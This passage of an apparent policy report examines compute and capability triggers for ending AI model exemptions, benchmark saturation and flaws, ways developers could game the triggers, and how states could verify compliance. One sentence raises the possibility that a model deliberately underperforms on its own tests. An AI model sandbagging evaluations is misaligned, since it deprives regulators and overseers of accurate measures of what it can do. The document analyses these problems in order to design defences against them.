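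If an exempt model had started at 8 hours and its exemption ended at 16, it would keep the exemption under the first method and lose it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure is the natural default, since a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may still be able to. The best remedy is probably to close the loophole and run the task again, which a licensing rule could require. In a test of hacking ability, the break-in is itself relevant evidence, and testers should record it separately.

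The scaffold can affect a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for the same model in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

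| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize reports scores from two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well each model does with the tools its maker designed for it. A trigger based on danger should use the Provider Adapter score, since customers and attackers will use the better tools. But Astra's score there is already near the maximum, so an updated Astra would show almost no gain however much it had improved. Its Standard score leaves 37 points of room but misses much of what the model can do. Neither scaffold gives a regulator a usable measurement, so the regulator needs a harder test.

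### Full marks and faulty questions

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, approached the maximum within 2026. Early in the year the best result was 31%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had solved 98% of a corrected version, missing only one problem. Later that month Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

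Small tests also give noisy results well before models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. An updated version that solved eight in one run would score a third higher but might be no more capable.

The corrected version exists because many of the original questions were wrong:

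- In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported faults in two Tier 4 problems. Epoch re-graded stored answers to one and re-ran the other on every model that had scored over 10%.
- In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems.
- In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* described an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

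Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. This matters little for identifying the best model, but a trigger compares a score with an earlier one, so an unchanged model would appear to have improved after the corrections.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, failed for a different reason, which is that some of its problems are faulty. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

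OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail, recalled from the software's release notes, that was missing from the problem description. OpenAI concluded that improvements in test scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training.

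A capability-based trigger can raise false alarms after ordinary updates if the new training data includes the test's answers. Heron's April refresh, for example, used recent web pages that might have discussed the answers, which would raise its score without making it any better at programming. Keeping tests private reduces this risk.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new test's tasks are broken. Scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could score above about 70%, so models must have passed some broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some tasks have tests too thin to catch an incomplete repair.

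Tests like these will stop being useful before an exemption of several years ends. Burden and colleagues designed their capability measure to stay relevant for about two years, and scores on Tier 4 rose from 31% to nearly full marks in well under a year. A regulator therefore needs a stock of harder tasks that it hasn't used yet. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is one possible source. It consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each in a form that a computer can check. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

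A test this hard would be useless for a weaker exempt model such as Heron, which would probably score zero before and after every update in its table. The test set has to range from what the exempt model can already do to well beyond it, and the regulator has to add harder tasks before models can solve nearly all the old ones. If the regulator runs both versions of a model on the old and new tasks while the old ones still distinguish them, it can put the two sets of scores on a common scale.

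### Testing the old model again

The regulator could compare an updated model's score with the score the exempt model got when the regime began, or it could retest the exempt model alongside the update. Old scores can be misleading if the test has since changed, as METR's scores for the same models did when it switched test suites.

| Model | First suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
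| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

If an exemption ended at a gain of 50% and the regulator had kept GPT-5's first score as the baseline, GPT-5 would have lost its exemption without an update. If the regulator had also kept the old score for the November version of GPT-4, an update could have doubled that model's horizon from 3.6 to 7.2 minutes and the model would still have kept its exemption, because its old score was 8.5 minutes.

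Better elicitation has the same effect as a new test suite. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights. OpenAI had preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI has an interest in showing that low scores come from the test, but its explanation is plausible, since the original scaffold made the model start reasoning afresh at every move.

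Journalists made a similar mistake in September. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard scaffold. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard scaffold Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%. If the gain had been smaller, the difference in scaffold alone could have put a model over a threshold.

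The baseline should therefore be a new test of the old model with today's tasks and elicitation. The trigger is meant to measure what the developer's update added. Some people will object that this baseline is too lenient, because better elicitation raises the old model's score and shrinks the measured gain. But if the old model was more dangerous than anyone knew, its regular retest in the best public scaffold will show that, and the regulator can respond without attributing the danger to the update.

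If models are tested with "today's elicitation", it would be fairer to run each version in the same few scaffolds and use its best result than to use only the newest scaffold. Developers design scaffolds to suit their latest models, so an old model may do worse in a new scaffold than in its own. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did better on its old software than on the new, but it found no such difference for the other three models.

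An old model can be retested only if it can still be run. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier table. Of the rest, some were no longer available to the public, some were too far behind to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Developers would therefore need to keep the software that runs old models as well as the weights, and testers would need to keep the raw results of each test. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, it recalculated recent models' horizons, which fell by up to 20%, without rerunning any tasks.

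### Cost, delay and notice

| | Added compute | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per update | Staff time to keep logs and apply the counting rules | Two full test runs, one for each version, plus a share of the cost of making the tests |
| Delay | None, if the developer files its plan | Testing starts once there is a trained version to test |
| Known before training | Yes, approximately | No |
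| Typical error | Up to 30% in each count, more if the rules are unclear | Often a factor of two for a single score, less for paired tests |

Test runs are fairly cheap next to a large training run. ARC Prize paid between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each of Astra's results, and the full budget for one model on FrontierMath Erdős is 68 × $300 = $20,400. Making good tests takes far more skilled labour than running them. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the later audit needed at least six engineers for each problem it examined. A regulator can use the same test on many exempt models, but has to repeat this work whenever models start scoring near the test's maximum.

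Compute clearly gives developers earlier notice than capability does. The European Commission lets them estimate compute from planned chip numbers and running times, and it set the 30% margin partly because they may have to make the estimate before training ends. In June, Heron's developer would know that the July update would add about 2% to Heron's training compute, or between 1.4% and 2.6% allowing for the margin. It would learn the capability gain only after training, and the result might still be too uncertain to show whether Heron had crossed the threshold.

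The rule needs a default for inconclusive tests. If an inconclusive result preserves the exemption, the developer has little reason to pay for a more precise test. If it ends the exemption, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy treated an unclear result as a crossed threshold, the developer has a reason to test more thoroughly, but harmless updates will sometimes need a full licence. A reasonable compromise would be to require a second, larger paired test and end the exemption if that is also inconclusive.

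## How each trigger can be gamed

Compute that a developer doesn't have to count and capabilities that its testers miss both help it keep its exemption, so some measurement errors will be deliberate. Owners of old power plants have had the same incentive since the 1970s, and economists have studied how they responded.

Owners can respond to a trigger in three ways. Evasion breaks a rule and usually depends on hiding something. Avoidance follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Owners can also hold back from improving a plant because the improvement would end the exemption, which is legal but leaves everyone with a worse plant.

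### What owners of old power plants did

In lawsuits filed in 1999 and 2000, the EPA accused nine utilities of modifying 46 plants without reporting the work, some of it from as early as 1979. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, raise the possibility that high maintenance spending at some plants was really investment, which owners booked as maintenance to avoid scrutiny. The campaign eventually put a third of the country's coal plants under court-approved settlements, which caused large falls in pollution, according to *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (2019). The settlements don't prove that owners hid anything, since the utilities claimed that the EPA had changed its definition of routine work.

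Keohane and colleagues mainly studied how owners behaved once they expected to be sued. The EPA signalled tougher enforcement in 1998 but didn't reveal its targets. The economists first estimated each plant's risk of a lawsuit, using data on 249 coal plants with units built before 1971. They found a higher risk for plants that had raised their emissions or invested heavily in earlier years, and for plants with large parent companies. The economists then compared this risk with monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants.

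Emissions fell most at the plants with the highest risk of being sued. A plant whose risk was one standard deviation (28 percentage points) higher cut its emissions by about 10% more in the months before the lawsuits. Plants that the EPA later sued cut theirs by about 18%. The median risk was 7%, so a typical plant barely changed its emissions. As a check, the economists reran the analysis as if the threat had begun earlier, and the effect disappeared.

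Owners cut emissions largely by burning coal with less sulphur. This seems to have worked, because plants that raised their emissions in the last year before the lawsuits were much more likely to be sued. An owner could therefore reduce the risk of a lawsuit over old building work by running the plant more cleanly for a while. The public got cleaner air, but the case also shows that firms quickly adjust whatever they think the regulator is watching.

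The evidence on abandoned improvements is weaker. In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but found no discernible effect on other inputs or emissions. Their 2006 draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describes an early version of the design, with a sample of 329 plants. Plants that already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas, served as the control group for plants without them, because losing the exemption would have affected them little.

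In one version of the draft's analysis, the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the control group between 1998 and 2002. Most other versions gave no statistically significant result. The data showed no loss of fuel efficiency and ruled out a loss of even 1%. Spending may have caught up after 2002, once the government had signalled that it would relax enforcement.

*The Unintended Disincentive In The Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) looked at more than 2,500 decisions to modify plants and 2,200 closures in New York State in the 1980s. It compared areas that met the national air standards with areas that didn't, where New Source Review is stricter. Plants in the stricter areas made fewer modifications, but the programme did little to speed up the closure of old, dirty plants.

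In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made its generating units more reliable and efficient. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company got around the ruling by agreeing not to run the plant harder than before, which critics said wasted part of the improvement.

For AI models, the equivalent loss would be a safety or security update that a developer skips because it might end the exemption. A very low compute threshold would discourage updates like Heron's February safety training, but a trigger that counts only capability gains wouldn't. The power plant studies suggest that the loss would be real but fairly modest. It could be larger for AI, because a boiler's owner saves fuel by keeping it in good repair, while a developer may get no similar benefit from a safety update.

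### Dividing the compute

Developers can avoid a compute trigger mostly by arranging the same work so that less of it counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) studied this kind of avoidance in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, focusing on the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. They wrote before President Trump revoked the 2023 US order they discuss, but most of the problems also apply to exemptions.

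A developer can avoid a compute threshold by dividing a large training run into steps. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would apparently have allowed this. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, trained it further with the same amount, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶.

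The remedy is cumulative counting, and Pistillo and Villalobos propose a version of it. Fine-tuning would count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They get this figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies by about 1% at random, so an improvement of 2% is the smallest that is clearly real. The extra compute it takes is

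0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%,

which they round up to 15%.

The 15% threshold is at least derived from a scaling law, while the EU's one-third threshold has no derivation. But the scaling law describes pre-training, and DeepSeek-R1 made large gains after pre-training with about 5% more GPU-hours. The calculation also gives the smallest detectable change, which doesn't show whether that change is dangerous. Still, Heron's 22% for the year would exceed the 15% threshold but not the EU's.

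Cumulative counting can also have gaps. If the regulator adds up only the last two years of changes, as the Clean Air Act's refinery rule does for replaced parts, a developer can add almost a third of the original compute every two years and nearly double the total in six. If the count never resets, a model that gets a harmless 20% refresh every year crosses the one-third threshold in its second year. Where compute only determines which models get tested, the regulator can solve this by resetting the compute count to zero when a model passes its test, while still measuring capability gains against the original version.

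### Dividing the work among firms

A developer could also share the work with other companies. Suppose three firms train Heron in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute of the model it receives. Each addition is below one third, but Heron's total rises from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to about 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An affiliate rule would add together the training done by companies under common ownership. It would miss independent contractors, so it should also cover anyone who trains the model on the developer's behalf. A simpler approach is to attach the compute count to the weights, so that it carries over to whoever receives the model. The second firm in the chain would then bring the added compute to 69% and end the exemption, regardless of who owns that firm.

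This works for a few companies with contracts and lawyers, but it works badly for models that anyone can download. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the website Hugging Face at the end of 2024, and most of their makers probably kept no compute records. A regulator would have to ignore additions of compute below a small fixed amount and accept that a long chain of them could go uncounted.

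### Moving the effort to where nobody counts it

Distillation may be the easiest way to improve a model without using much compute that counts toward the legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model for sale. Regulators who look only at released models would miss the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model this way, or through related reinforcement learning techniques, can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten.

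They suggest two remedies. A model could fall under the rules whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or the threshold could be ten times lower for distilled models. For exemptions, a rule based on the teacher looks better, because the compute savings from distillation vary a lot and reach tenfold only at the top of the range. An exempt model could lose its exemption, or at least need a test, whenever its developer deliberately trains it on the outputs of a more capable model. A rule based only on where the weights came from would miss this, since distillation can pass on ability without copying any weights.

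A developer could also game the EU's counting rules, which exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. It could post its synthetic data on a website before training on it, and so avoid counting that compute. A licensing rule could prevent this by counting the compute used to generate any training data that came from the developer or its affiliates, even if they published it.

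Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger one. In published experiments, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds to match. An exemption rule could instead adjust the compute count upward to offset the reduction. An expansion run that adds 20% to the original compute would then count as 25% if the reduction was 20%, and as 83% if it was 76%. That range is too wide for a precise rule, so it seems simpler to require a capability test whenever a developer enlarges an exempt model and trains the result.

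The developer can also use more compute each time the model answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. Raising that a thousandfold can improve the model about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, so they would treat it as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. They admit that the conversion varies between tasks and that answering every request this way may be too expensive. That is probably right for ordinary customers, but an attacker with one valuable target might pay anyway. This is a reason to record the largest amount of reasoning the developer offers and to retest the model when that amount rises.

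Legislators can't list every trick in advance. Tax law often deals with this through a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI regulator could have a similar power over training plans. But developers would be less sure which updates keep the exemption, and certainty was one of the main reasons for using compute as the trigger. A narrower rule, covering only divided runs and work routed through other firms, would create less uncertainty.

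### Tests that find too little

A capability-based trigger doesn't depend on how the developer arranged the training, so most of these manoeuvres don't work against it. The developer instead has a reason to influence how capability is measured, and it usually knows the model better than anyone else.

The choice of test matters most when several seem reasonable. A developer that expects a large gain in programming would prefer a broad average in which programming is one of many subjects. It could also favour an old test on which the exempt model already scored close to the maximum. It could defend either choice on technical grounds. The regulator should therefore pick the tests before the developer knows its results, and the developer should have to report every test it ran.

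Extra effort on elicitation can only hurt a developer that wants to stay exempt. Suppose the exempt version of a model solves 20% of a set of tasks and a gain of 30 points ends the exemption. After three weeks of work on prompts and tools, the developer's testers get the updated model to 45%. A fourth week would bring it to 50% and end the exemption, so the developer has a reason to stop after the third, and it can do so without lying. A developer acting in good faith could also stop there, since teams have deadlines and there is always another technique to try.

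Developers can also game the tests through timing. A developer could test a model before its training is finished, or test it in July and release new tools for it in August. If exempt models are retested every six months on a known date, a developer can release its biggest update the day after a retest and avoid another for nearly six months. The rule should require a test of the exact version that the developer will release, including its tools, and regulators should do some retests at short notice.

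A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform on a test, or possibly the model could deliberately underperform on its own. A licensing law should treat either as a serious violation.

Independent testers remove the conflict of interest only if the developer doesn't choose them. Otherwise, a testing firm that keeps finding large gains may not be hired again. The regulator could assign testers and pay them from a fee on all exempt models. But outside testers know the model less well than its developer does and may bring out less of its ability, so the developer should have to give them its best tools and prompts.

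Undisclosed test questions prevent developers from training on the answers and make it harder for them to pick a favourable test. The regulator has to replace the questions regularly, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see them once testers have used them.

A duty to test with full effort needs a standard that a court could apply. One option is to require at least the tools, settings and reasoning time that the developer uses in its products and advertising. Developers want high scores when they are selling a model, so the regulator can compare the licensing test with the launch announcement. If a model scored 70% in the announcement and 45% in the licensing test on similar tasks, the developer would have to explain the difference. An executive could also sign a statement that the company knows of no method that would have produced a clearly better result, which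 would make it riskier to stop testing early.

### Keeping the old model alive

Exempting old equipment from new rules gives its owners a reason to keep it running longer. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that exemption from the Clean Air Act's sulphur dioxide rules lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 85% of exempt boilers would still be running after ten years, compared with 66% without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper puts the damage from the extra pollution at up to $2.5 billion a year.

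An AI model left unchanged is less likely to last that long. Newer models overtake it within a year or two and customers leave, whereas electricity from a 50-year-old boiler is as good as any other. The risk is that the developer keeps improving the old model because a new one would need a licence. This may be cheaper even when starting again would produce a safer or more efficient model. The trigger limits these improvements, but a developer can still make as many as it allows.

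The incentive to game a trigger depends on how much stricter the rules are for licensed models than for exempt ones. Bushnell and Wolfram note that the US market in sulphur dioxide permits should in theory have reduced the bias towards old plants, because both old and new plants had to pay for their emissions. A licensing regime could similarly narrow the gap by applying some of the licence requirements, such as incident reporting and protection of the weights, to exempt models. It could also speed up full licensing for small changes to a model that the regulator has already assessed.

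### Inflating the baseline

If a compute or capability trigger measures change, the developer benefits from a high starting point. A developer gaming the trigger would have to inflate that starting point before the exemption begins or while filing its first report.

With a relative compute threshold, a developer can get a larger allowance by overstating the original compute. Heron's developer could report 5.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still be within the 30% margin that the EU accepts. The allowance, one third of the reported figure, would then be 1.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 4.5 × 10²⁴ more than the true figure would allow, or half the compute of the April update. The regulator could ask for the training logs and, if they are missing, use the low end of the plausible range for the original compute. This would give developers a reason to keep their logs.

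Under a capability trigger, a developer could train the model on the test's own questions shortly before the baseline test, so that later gains look smaller. Retesting the stored January version on new, undisclosed questions removes most of this advantage. The developer could also rush through more training before the deadline to make the model more capable. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* that firms may adjust their behaviour before a regulation takes effect. A retest can't correct for the extra training, because the model really is more capable. The remedy is to set the cut-off at the date the government first proposes the rule, as the Clean Air Act's performance standards do.

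On that date, the developer should also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. Without this deposit, a developer could train a better model in March and claim that it had existed in January.

### What an auditor could find later

The lawsuits over old power plants were possible because physical work leaves records. Before suing, the EPA wrote to boiler manufacturers to ask about every coal unit above 25 megawatts built since 1930 and about changes to those units since 1978, according to an industry newsletter that Keohane and colleagues cite. Suppliers have little reason to destroy such records, even when a plant's owner has a reason to.

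AI training leaves records of the same sort, although regulators would have to require developers to keep many of them.

| Conduct | What an auditor could examine | Could the auditor prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a training run | Chip logs, cloud invoices, electricity use, saved copies of the model | Probably |
| Dividing training into steps or among firms | Dates of runs, contracts, transfers of weights | Yes, but it is a violation only if the rule covers it |
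| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Training data and the requests that generated it | Usually, if the developer had to keep them |
| Overstating the original compute | Logs of the original run | Yes, unless the logs are gone |
| Picking a favourable test | Results of every test, including the ones left out of the report | Only if the developer had to record them all |
| Choosing a convenient date | Dates of training, testing and release | The dates, but rarely the motive |
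| Making little effort at elicitation | Test records and the stored weights | The low score, but rarely that it was deliberate |
| Skipping a useful update | Perhaps internal messages | Hardly ever |

Gaming a compute trigger leaves better evidence than gaming a capability test. Most of it is also legal avoidance, which a well-drafted rule can prohibit, and regulators could then find violations in the compute records. Weak elicitation, where testers don't try hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities, is harder to deal with because proving it means showing what work the testers left out.

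Stored weights help to some extent, because an auditor can rerun a model three years later and find that it could do far more than its developer reported. But the better result may come from techniques that nobody had when the model was first tested, in which case the developer did nothing wrong. So the auditor would have to use only tools that were available then, which is another reason to keep the old software.

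Skipped updates are the hardest to find. Economists detected the missing investment in power plants only by comparing hundreds of plants, and even then most of the draft's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There may be only a few dozen exempt AI models, so a regulator couldn't rely on the same statistics. It would have to prevent the problem by making sure that a developer loses little time or money by going ahead with a harmless update.

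## What other states could verify

A domestic auditor can rely on the courts to make a developer hand over chip logs and stored weights, but a foreign government can't. If the United States and China each licensed advanced models and exempted their old ones, each would want to know whether the other ended exemptions once a model had changed enough. If either suspected the other of leaving exemptions in place, it would have little reason to hold its own developers to the full licence.

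*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the main political obstacle as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because revealing the evidence that proves compliance may leave a state less secure. An inspector who read Heron's training code to check its compute could learn the methods that make Heron good, and one who copied the weights would have the model itself. The data centres used for training may also do secret military work. An international trigger therefore has to depend on something a foreign inspector can check without learning much else.

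Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four checks. For Heron's April update, inspectors would have to establish that:

- the developer did the training it declared;
- that training, or the model it produced, stays within the rule;
- the declared data centres did no other large training;
- the country has no large data centres that it failed to declare.

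Anyone cheating will choose whichever of these four the inspectors check least well, so good evidence on three of them is of little use if the evidence on the fourth is weak.

### Counting chips and reading records

Chips are easier for outsiders to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring who owns which chips would also help a rival far less than sharing weights or code, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

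Inspectors could start counting chips at once if states let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which they count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The count gives an upper limit on training compute. If each chip manages 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 2,000 chips can't do more than about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. But the count doesn't show whether the chips trained Heron, answered customers' questions or forecast the weather.

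Most proposals for finding that out go back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and saves a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
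3. Chip-producing countries track every chip from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
5. The developer shows that its transcript would have produced the fingerprinted weights, using a method that keeps the data and weights hidden from the inspectors.

The transcript would suit an exemption rule well because it would show the total compute, the share of training steps that were reinforcement learning, and the model's test scores during training. Shavit gives an example of a combined rule, under which a model given more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on programming may not exceed a set test score. A treaty could therefore set a separate, lower limit for post-training, or use a compute filter followed by a test, and inspectors could check either from the same record.

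But Shavit's design had open problems. Chips can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so the design would let owners keep some chips out of the scheme. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold without the necessary security features. The design also did not cover small-scale fine-tuning, which is how many exempt models would change.

Baker and colleagues add other sources of evidence: network devices that record what chips send each other, sensors that measure the chips' power use, and people who provide information through whistleblower programmes, interviews or spying. They conclude that the evidence from people could give some assurance with little preparation. The technical methods will probably stay open to cheating until researchers have done much more work on them.

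Work from 2026 has made a little progress on this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) showed, in a laboratory test on a single chip, that the current a chip draws can reveal whether it is doing only its declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already log chip-hours and power draw for commercial reasons. It adds that outsiders can roughly estimate a site's FLOPs from its electricity use, but can't tell from electricity alone whether the site is training AI or simulating the climate.

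| Method | What inspectors would learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | The most training a site could do | Possible now, if the state allows access |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who used how many chip-hours | Records exist, but foreign inspectors would need permission to see them |
| Electricity use | Rough size of a large cluster's workload | Possible now, but doesn't identify training |
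| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Hidden training that somebody reveals | Possible now, with unknown reliability |
| Fingerprints saved by the chips | Which weights were in memory, and when | Proposed |
| Network recorders | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Proposed |
| Partial re-running of the training | Whether the transcript is true | Proposed |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. This is a fairly strong claim because they assumed difficult conditions, with training spread over many small sites and governments using AI for secret work.

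States could also verify that an exempt model hasn't changed much, instead of measuring how much it has. MIRI's draft treaty would allow limits on how fast chips in a data centre can exchange data, so that they can run existing models for customers but are poor at large-scale training. It also discusses permanent on-site inspectors, comparing them to those in American slaughterhouses. A country could reserve some data centres for exempt models on these terms, though slow links would do less to stop training runs that need few chips.

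### How small an update can hide

Suppose an exempt model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, one chip does 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. An update that uses one third of the original compute takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,100 chips running for 100 days. An update that uses 5% needs about 165 chips for the same period.

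Shavit's sampling formula gives an idea of how much harder the small update is to catch. If D is the number of chip-days of training that would prove a violation and C is the number of chips in existence, inspectors need to examine about

885 × C / D

chips a year. An inspected chip is evidence if the update used it and it saved a fingerprint recently enough. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average and inspections aimed at catching a run within 30 days, which gives a 95% chance that a chip in use has saved one. Inspectors who can expect 2.3 such chips in their sample have a 90% chance of finding at least one, and 2.3 / 0.95 × 365 comes to about 885.

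The table uses Shavit's projection of 10 million chips worldwide and his estimate that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Size of update | FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 80,000 | 80 |
| 5% | 5 × 10²³ | 165 | 535,000 | 535 |
| 1% | 10²³ | 33 | 2.7 million | 2,700 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. An inspectorate of that size could probably handle a one-third trigger but not a 1% trigger.

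Even these numbers overstate the inspectors' chances. They apply only if every chip saves fingerprints, which today's chips don't do. Only fingerprints from training beyond the permitted amount count as evidence of a violation, since earlier ones show a legal update. The odds therefore hold only if the developer uses twice its allowance. If it stopped at 40% when the limit was one third, it would leave only a fifth as much evidence. Faster chips also make detection harder, because the 5% update needs only 55 chips if they are three times as fast.

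DeepSeek-R1 is more worrying than the 5% example because its gains were large. It used 147,000 GPU-hours, equal to only 61 chips running for 100 days, and creating its example answers would have taken about two chips for the same period.

A developer can also hide an update inside a data centre that inspectors know about. If inspectors could account for the work of a 100,000-chip cluster to within 2%, which would be impressive, 2,000 chips' worth of computing would still be unexplained, nearly twice what the one-third update needs. Baker and colleagues restrict their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller violations may be indistinguishable from statistical noise. The one-third update is slightly below that scale. A cheat could also spread the chips over several sites, which makes it harder to dismiss small data centres as unimportant.

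Under a compute treaty, other states would therefore mostly be unable to verify small changes. A national regulator can use a 1% filter, because it can demand the developer's logs and punish false ones. Other states would have to trust that regulator or hope for a whistleblower. They could verify large updates to large models much more easily. One third of Heron's original compute, for example, is about 5,000 chips for 100 days, while one third of a 10²⁴ FLOP model's is only 110 chips for the same period. Detection depends on the absolute amount of compute, so a treaty threshold set as a share of the original compute would be enforceable for some models and not for others.

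### What a change of architecture would reveal

To check a trigger based on architecture, inspectors would need a description of the model's design before and after each update, and probably the training code to confirm the description. This information is among the most valuable a developer has. A rival can do little with the knowledge that a company owns 50,000 chips, but can use a better way of handling long documents within weeks. Baker and colleagues count algorithms, along with model weights, as the core intellectual property of AI companies. If the armed forces use the model, its design may also be a military secret.

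A program that both sides had inspected might reveal less, by comparing the two designs inside a sealed computer and reporting only "same" or "changed". But many changes are harmless, such as merging LoRA's small extra matrices into the main weights, so if the program reported "changed", somebody would have to look at the design to decide whether the change mattered. A state that wanted to keep its methods secret would presumably refuse to allow that.

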